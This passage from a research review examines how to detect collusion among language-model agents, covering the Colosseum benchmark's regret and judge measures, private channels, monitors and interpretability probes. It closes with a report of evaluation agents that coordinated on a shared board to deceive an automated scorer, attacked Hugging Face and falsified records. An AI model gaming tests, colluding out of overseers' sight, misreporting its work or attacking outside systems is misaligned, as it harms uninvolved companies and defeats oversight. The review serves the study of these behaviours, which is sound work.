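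Repeating those values could be priming, because the payoffs were already in each agent's context. To test whether the numbers affected the receiver, Buscemi and colleagues replaced them with random numbers from a computer. In one-round games, agents' choices depended on numbers that another agent had written but not on the random ones. This shows that agents responded to something in the messages, but a receiver might react to a familiar payoff even if the sender meant nothing by it.

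The effect on cooperation differed between models and had no consistent direction. Messages with some structure tended to reduce cooperation when prompts described agents as selfish. Buscemi and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring messages for departures from randomness, which occurred in all four models, instead of relying on changes in behaviour. Such monitoring could suggest that a channel is in use, but could not show whether the agents were colluding. These games had no buyers or other outsiders who could lose from the agents' cooperation.

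### Why similar wording is weak evidence

Fish and colleagues' agents raised prices without reading each other's text. Their written plans shared themes that depended on the prompt. Agents given the first prompt wrote more about maintaining prices, and those given the second wrote more about undercutting. Similar plans can therefore arise without any contact, as shared wording does in pseudo-dyads.

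Agents can also converge on a word while cooperating harmlessly. The earlier version of *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* reports that "stag" made up 73% of messages in cooperative rounds of the stag hunt. The word was useful because it named the choice all four agents had to make. Sellers might converge on "ninety-five" for the same reason, and a measure of repeated words would give similar results in both cases.

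Similar behaviour has the same weakness. Sellers in a competitive market often charge similar prices because none of them can charge much more than the others. In Garra's experiment, the two DeepSeek agents' prices followed each other more closely than the GPT-4 agents' prices but were nearer to the competitive level. Similarity is even less useful for detecting market division, which makes firms less alike. Jain and Kiran's firms specialised until each made a different product.

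## Telling collusion from cooperation on a shared task

Sellers in a market are supposed to act separately, so the profit index can use what they would earn that way as its zero point. But agents on a shared task are supposed to coordinate, so doing better than separate agents would isn't by itself a sign of collusion. For example, if six agents choose software tickets without consulting one another, two of them may well fix the same bug while another bug goes unfixed. A team can avoid this by talking, without colluding.

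A shared task has no equivalent of the competitive price. The natural baseline is the joint objective, meaning what the team as a whole has to achieve. An auditor can work out the best result the team could have reached, then measure how far short the team fell and whether some agents did better than others. This requires the objective to be written as a formula.

### The joint objective and overall regret

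Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, meet this requirement by building their tasks as distributed constraint optimization problems. In such a problem, each agent controls one or more choices, and each choice has a fixed list of options. A set of functions scores combinations of choices, and the joint objective is their sum:

F(x) = f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_K(x)

Here x is a set of choices, one for every decision in the problem. When agents schedule meetings, for example, each agent picks time slots for the person it represents, and the functions score attendance. The agents discuss their plans in ordinary language, but a program can score their final choices.

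In one of the three tasks in *Colosseum*, agents divide up software tickets. Each agent represents an engineer with particular skills and limited free hours, and it claims one ticket or skips. The team gains points for every claimed ticket, with more for urgent ones. It loses points for duplicate claims and for the work each ticket takes, and the deduction for work is larger if the engineer lacks the skills or hours for it.

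If x* is the best possible set of choices and x̃ is the one the agents made, the team's overall regret is

Δ = F(x*) − F(x̃)

Nakamura and colleagues usually rescale this so that 0 is the best result and 1 the worst.

Honest agents can also leave some regret. In one log, two agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, discussed who should take which ticket. Their costs for two of the tickets were:

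| Agent | Review ticket | Test ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Gillian | 1.12 | 1.57 |
| Stefania | 1.75 | 2.45 |

Stefania suggested that Gillian take the review, since Gillian would lose fewer points on it, and offered to do the test or another ticket. If Stefania did the test, the team would lose 3.57 points on the two tickets. If they swapped, it would lose only 3.32, because Gillian's advantage is larger on the test, which is the longer ticket. With everything else unchanged, Stefania's polite suggestion would add 0.25 to the team's regret, and Stefania would bear the extra loss.

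### A formal definition of collusion

To represent collusion, Nakamura and colleagues let a coalition of agents follow a different objective from the rest of the team:

F_λ(x) = (1 − λ) F(x) + λ F_c(x)

F_c is the coalition's objective, which by default is to maximize its own members' total reward. The coalition pursues only the team's objective when λ is 0 and only its own when λ is 1. An outcome that such a coalition produces is Δ-collusive, where Δ is the team's overall regret.

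This definition measures the damage to the team. Zeng and Rudzicz instead use a definition from Foxabbott and colleagues (2023), which compares the rewards that agents receive. Under this second definition, agents collude if they gain together at someone else's expense, whatever they intended. A stronger version also requires the agents' behaviour to be an equilibrium both with and without the collusion, meaning that no agent could do better by changing only its own behaviour.

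The two definitions can disagree. Suppose four agents share four tickets, two worth 10 points and two worth 4, no matter who takes them. Two of the agents privately agree to take the valuable pair. The team still earns 28 points, the most it can, so Δ is 0. But the agreement leaves the other two agents with 8 points between them, when a random split would have given them 14 on average.

### Coalition advantage

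*Colosseum* has a second measure for unequal gains. An agent's own regret is the best reward it could have obtained by changing only its own choice, minus the reward it did obtain. The coalition advantage compares the average regret of the two groups:

coalition advantage = mean regret outside the coalition − mean regret inside it

If the average regret is 0.1 inside the coalition and 0.3 outside it, the coalition's advantage is 0.2, which means its members are, on average, closer to their best available rewards than the other agents are.

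This figure does not show whether the others lost anything. If every agent had a regret of 0.2 before the coalition formed, the outsiders' regret has risen to 0.3, and the coalition may well have harmed them. Suppose instead that every agent starts at 0.4, and the coalition ends at 0.1 and the others at 0.35. The advantage is 0.25, which is higher than before, but if the best reward available to each agent stayed the same, everyone gained. Two agents that share a useful idea and benefit from it most would produce this pattern. An auditor therefore needs the outsiders' rewards from before and after the coalition formed, as well as the advantage.

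The advantage can also be zero when some agents have lost out. In the example with four tickets, suppose an agent earns no points for claiming a ticket that another agent already has. The outsiders then have no better option than their 4-point tickets, so their regret is 0, as are the coalition's regret and the overall regret. Neither measure reveals the private agreement. How often this happens depends on how the software scores duplicate claims.

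The hospital task, in which departments schedule patients while one agent distributes scarce supplies, shows why Nakamura and colleagues report both overall regret and coalition advantage. When a coalition that included the supplies agent tried to maximise its own reward, normalized overall regret stayed between 0.04 and 0.09, about the same as without collusion. Only the coalition's advantage, which was usually positive, gave any sign of collusion. Other coalitions had instructions to damage the team even if they harmed themselves. When these coalitions included the supplies agent, they raised overall regret to between 0.16 and 0.30. Overall regret is the better measure for these coalitions because they also harmed themselves.

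Coalitions made up only of departments were less effective because they had fewer ways to affect the others, so an agent's position can matter as much as its aim.

### Scoring the messages

Neither regret measure takes into account what agents write. Nakamura and colleagues therefore had another language model, GPT-5.4, read the messages and score them from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 5 (clear and central). Each score is the average over three prompts. The simplest prompt is about whether collusion occurred, and the other two are about attempts to influence, deceive or manipulate agents in other channels.

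Three people checked the judge by rating 36 transcripts with the same three prompts. The judge's ranking agreed fairly well with the human consensus on the simple prompt (a rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement), but less well on the other two (0.37 and 0.42). The raters also agreed less with one another on the most detailed prompt. The judge did not differ significantly from individual raters, but 36 transcripts are too few to rule out a sizeable difference.

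The sample also included both runs in which agents were instructed to collude and runs in which they were not. A judge can do well on such a sample by recognising the obvious cases. The correlations do not show how well the judge distinguishes two agents that are colluding from two that are dividing up work in private, which is harder.

### A private channel for two agents

The main experiment tested whether agents would collude without being told to. Nakamura and colleagues ran each of 19 models with and without a private channel between two randomly chosen agents. The agents had the same task and prompts in both conditions, and the software presented the private channel no differently from the public one. In a third condition, the two agents were also told in a prompt that they belonged to a secret coalition and should maximise its reward.

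| Change from the runs with no private channel | Private channel only | Private channel and coalition prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Models with any rise in coalition advantage | 57.89% (11 of 19) | 78.95% (15 of 19) |
| Models whose judge score rose by at least 1 | 10.53% (2 of 19) | 78.95% (15 of 19) |

An increase in 11 of 19 models is close to what chance would produce. If the private channel had no effect, each model's advantage would be about equally likely to rise or fall, and at least 11 would rise about 32% of the time. At least 15 would rise only about 1% of the time, so the result with the coalition prompt is much harder to explain by chance.

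The paper's own significance tests lead to the same conclusion. They compare runs with matching random seeds, ten per model, and average over all 19 models. With the private channel alone, coalition advantage rose by 0.31 points of reward (95% interval −0.52 to 1.19). For comparison, coalitions of GPT-5.4 mini agents with a coalition prompt averaged an advantage of 3.8 in the ticket task. The test found no reliable gain from the private channel alone, though it cannot exclude a modest one.

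The judge score rose by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 5, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.71. The average rise is significantly greater than any margin up to 0.34, but it is small for that scale, and how to interpret it depends on what the judge was responding to.

Part of the rise may come from the judge's prompts. Two of the three ask about influence on agents in other channels or on other message boards. The runs without a private channel had only one board, so no such influence was possible. The third, the simple prompt, assigns a score of 2 to mild coordination "that could be normal cooperation". A transcript that scored 2 on that prompt and 0 on the other two would average 0.67, so ordinary teamwork in private could account for a rise of 0.51.

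The style of a model's messages may also matter. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose judge score rose, wrote longer messages and was more willing to coordinate. Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose score did not change, wrote terse messages that mostly announced which ticket it would take. A smaller judge model, GPT-5.4 nano, gave lower scores and found less collusion without the coalition prompt.

In a follow-up, Nakamura and colleagues increased the number of seeds from 10 to 50 for GPT-4.1 mini. The private channel raised the model's coalition advantage by 2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. They had picked this model because its advantage rose so much in the first test, which makes a chance result more likely, especially if the 50 seeds included the original 10. They call the result exploratory and did not repeat the test with other models. Still, it suggests that some models might use private contact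 to gain an advantage without being told to.

In *Colosseum*, a private channel changed what agents wrote in ways that raised the judge's scores across models, but it did not reliably change who benefited. This supports a narrower claim than the abstract's conclusion that most models have a propensity to collude when they have a secret channel.

### When words and actions disagree

By combining the two kinds of evidence, Nakamura and colleagues distinguish three forms of collusion.

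| | Coalition gains an advantage | Coalition gains no advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Messages look collusive | Direct collusion | Attempted collusion |
| Messages do not look collusive | Hidden collusion | No sign of collusion |

The paper also calls attempted collusion "collusion on paper". Agents running Kimi K2, for example, planned to favour each other in the ticket task but often failed to choose the tickets that would have benefited them. To test whether other agents had claimed those tickets first, the researchers let the coalition go first, but it still gained no significant advantage.

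Colluders can also hurt themselves by making the same choices, because a coalition on this task needs its members to choose differently, just as the whole team does. In some runs, coalition members tried to steer the others by claiming authority or offering favours. These tactics sometimes more than doubled the coalition's own regret, because its members ended up claiming the same attractive ticket.

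Hidden collusion is harder to establish than an open plan to take the best tickets, because the agents leave no incriminating message and an auditor can only point to their better results. Two randomly chosen agents will often do better than the rest of their team in a single run by luck, so an auditor who labelled every such pair as hidden colluders would accuse many honest agents. An advantage is worth treating as evidence only if it recurs over many runs when compared with runs that have no private channel.

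The paper's main text describes the runs without a coalition prompt as more hidden, because 11 models had a higher advantage but only two had a judge score at least one point higher. An appendix describes the same runs as mostly attempted, because the average judge score rose reliably and the average advantage did not.

The disagreement comes from the cut-offs. The main text counts any rise in advantage but ignores rises of less than one point in the judge score. The judge score rose by only 0.51 on average, so most models' messages can easily become somewhat more suspicious without reaching that cut-off. The appendix's description fits the data better, provided the judge is detecting attempted collusion and not just private teamwork.

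### Private messages that read as cooperation

The sample messages in *Colosseum* show how hard it can be to tell collusion from cooperation. In one ticket run, the researchers had told two agents, Afton and Sheri, to act as a secret coalition. Afton privately told Sheri that they both wanted to avoid heavier tickets. It proposed taking one that fitted its hours and leaving another for Sheri, and added, "Let's finalize this soon so we don't overlap!"

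Without the coalition prompt, this would be a good message for a team member to send. Duplicate claims lower the whole team's score, and matching tickets to free hours lowers the team's costs. Wanting to avoid heavier tickets is slightly suspicious, but any engineer with few hours left might want the same.

Afton then told another agent, Elda, on the public board that a different ticket would suit Elda's greater availability. The message alone doesn't show whether this advice was honest, so an auditor would also need Elda's costs for each ticket. If the recommended ticket was the best one for both Elda and the team, the coalition only helped with the task. But the advice was part of a plan to mislead if Elda had a better option that Afton wanted to keep free for the coalition.

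Other messages are less ambiguous. In another run, Sheri suggested that the two of them encourage outsiders to take particular tickets "without drawing attention to our strategy". This message contains an aim that the outsiders would object to and a reason for hiding it. Shared vocabulary would not distinguish it from the first message, since the same ticket names appear in both.

Nakamura and colleagues also tested a monitor that read the private channel and reported suspicious messages on the public board. With GPT-5.4 mini agents that had the coalition prompt, the monitor reduced the average coalition advantage from 3.80 to 0.42 (p = 0.014). It had instructions to flag any private agreement about which agents would take which tickets, whatever its effect on the others. That rule covers Afton's message, but it would also cover the same message from an honest pair. The test shows that exposing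 private agreements can remove their benefit, but not that the monitor can pick out the harmful ones, because every pair in the test had instructions to collude.

### Secrecy, unknown coalitions and intent

*Colosseum* cannot fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of extra communication. Its private channel both hid messages from the rest of the team and gave two agents more opportunity to talk. Two people with an extra meeting would probably coordinate better even if everyone else could read the minutes. A useful control would give two agents an extra channel that the whole team can read. Any difference between the results with this channel and with the private one would come from secrecy.

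The auditor also has to know which agents belong to the coalition, since the formula subtracts one group's average from the other's. In the experiments, the researchers had created the private channel and knew who was using it. An outside auditor would have to consider 15 possible pairs among six agents, or 57 possible groups if a coalition can have any size from two to six. If the auditor chose the two agents with the lowest regret, their advantage could never be negative, whether or not they had colluded. The auditor would therefore have to compare the largest advantage in a suspicious run with the largest in honest runs.

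Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, treat collusion detection as a statistical test in which the colluding group is unknown. One approach scores every possible group and keeps the highest score, while another averages over the groups. They know of no test that is best for every group size and strength of evidence, and in their experiments no method did best on every task.

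A probe is a small classifier trained to recognise some property from a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while reading and writing. Rose and colleagues trained probes on committee discussions in which some agents had instructions to collude, then combined the probe scores of all the agents in a group.

In a different task, a blackjack game with hidden signals, the best method for each of four open models separated colluding groups from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen colluding case scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing gives 0.5. The methods transferred only partly to settings where agents colluded without being instructed to. In one such setting, agents mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes, so someone reading the transcripts would have missed nearly all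 of the collusion.

Another limit of *Colosseum* is that it infers collusion from behaviour and does not measure intent. Probes would help if they could detect a decision to collude, but Mohsin and Rahman (2026) argue in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* that existing probes mostly detect something else. In earlier tests, every colluding agent was told to collude and no honest agent was, so a probe could score perfectly by recognising the instructions, without detecting the agent's decision.

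The control group was made up of refusers, agents that received the same instructions as the colluders plus a sentence stating that they had decided not to collude. A probe built by the published method could not tell the colluders from the refusers (AUROC 0.46). A second detector, which looks for agents whose internal states differ from normal, flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

Mohsin and Rahman then trained a probe with refusers among its honest examples. It separated the two groups perfectly at first, but its AUROC fell to 0.61 when they removed the instructions from the agents' context. The probe had probably relied on the extra sentence in the refusers' instructions. Removing text also gives a probe unfamiliar input, which may explain some of the drop.

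A further test gave every agent the same prompt and let each decide whether to collude. A probe trained on these choices reached an AUROC of 0.73 with the instructions removed, which is some evidence that activations carry information about the decision itself. The probe was still a weak alarm, catching 45% of collusion attempts at a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of honest groups.

These results also affect how to interpret the judge's scores in *Colosseum*. The coalition prompt contains the words "secret coalition", and the simple judging prompt looks for secrecy and coalition coordination. Agents tend to reuse wording from their context, so some of the high scores in the prompted runs may reflect the language of the instructions more than a decision to follow them. Scoring a group of agents that received the prompt and refused would show how much the wording alone raises the scores.

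A judge who reads only the public discussion may also have little evidence of collusion. Mohsin and Rahman found that in 57% of attempts, no colluder publicly argued for the coalition's preferred option before the vote. A simple rule that checked for votes for that option identified collusion almost perfectly (AUROC 0.990), but only after the group had made its decision.

### The attack on Hugging Face

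An incident outside these experiments prompted Abrahamsson and colleagues' study of shared memory. The main account of it is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. It had launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task, and meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

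According to METR, about 95% of the agents came from an internal research model and the rest from GPT-5.6 Sol. Many of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. On the board, they found others with the same problem and the same interest in getting a passing score anyway.

Much of what the agents wrote resembles ordinary teamwork. METR counted about 37,400 messages that shared information or ideas, 19,300 questions or requests, and 3,800 that coordinated work. In one exchange, an agent asked another for help with a task, and the second replied that it did not have what the first needed but offered to review its work. Agents also passed their notes to others with the same task, so that newcomers did not have to start from the beginning.

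Larger projects soon formed around the common aim of finding a general way to deceive the automated scorer. One agent became a major coordinator. While active, it sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board, and other agents divided its assignments into smaller ones. Nine of the 30 agents that METR sampled at random had received work that originated with this coordinator.

The agents also developed conventions for managing shared work, such as announcing a hold or allowing time for a veto, which sometimes worked and sometimes led to conflict. One agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to object before it went ahead. Another convention, the personal mailbox, seems to have had more than one origin. One agent created a mailbox that nobody used, and about five hours later another apparently had the same idea independently. A third then copied an existing mailbox. The finished mailboxes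 would look alike whether an agent copied the idea or came up with it independently. Pseudo-dyads address the same problem in studies of wording.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the effort to understand the scorer. Some agents thought data held there might contain clues about how it worked. After one agent gained access and others confirmed it, hundreds left their projects to join. METR looked at 533 agents that had already been on the board for some time, and over 90% soon took part. Agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, but cited its value to the group's research as a reason for joining. METR also describes a general inclination to help their peers.

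This case counts as collusion because the agents worked together to defeat the test they were supposed to take and attacked a company that had no part in it. But the measures in *Colosseum* would be difficult to apply to it.

Calculating overall regret requires a joint objective, which OpenAI had not given these agents. OpenAI wanted a valid measurement of what each agent could do alone. Some agents used the board to look for the intended solutions to their tasks, which would count as good cooperation on a team project but undermined this test. Using the scorer's points as the joint objective would be misleading, because a successful cheat would have raised every agent's score.

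Some agents volunteered for experiments that risked making them fail their own tasks, so that the others could learn from the results. Coalition advantage, which is based on each agent's reward, would count these sacrifices as losses for the coalition, although they are some of the clearest evidence of a common effort. It would also leave out Hugging Face, which was not a participant and had no reward in the test. By the end of the period that METR examined, the agents had not found the general method they wanted, so a measure of their gains would count this as only attempted collusion, even though they had already broken into another company's systems.

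Their messages and reasoning were more informative, because agents discussed cheating openly. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in a shorter post with the same title that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. When they tried to conceal something, it was mostly from the automated scorer. Still, at least 96 transcripts contained false records of what an agent had done. All the cases METR found were small tests and easy to notice, but auditors who rely on such records have to consider whether agents can alter them.

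It is less clear why the agents cooperated so readily. A researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in some situations. Some may have treated requests on the board as legitimate instructions rather than choosing to join a scheme for their own benefit. METR did not investigate how the training contributed.

The investigation had other limits. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so it had to delegate much of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. The team found errors in that analysis and expects that others remain. OpenAI had selected the transcripts, mostly by searching for agents that had used the board. The high rate of participation therefore applies to agents already in contact with the group, not to the tens of thousands OpenAI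 had launched.
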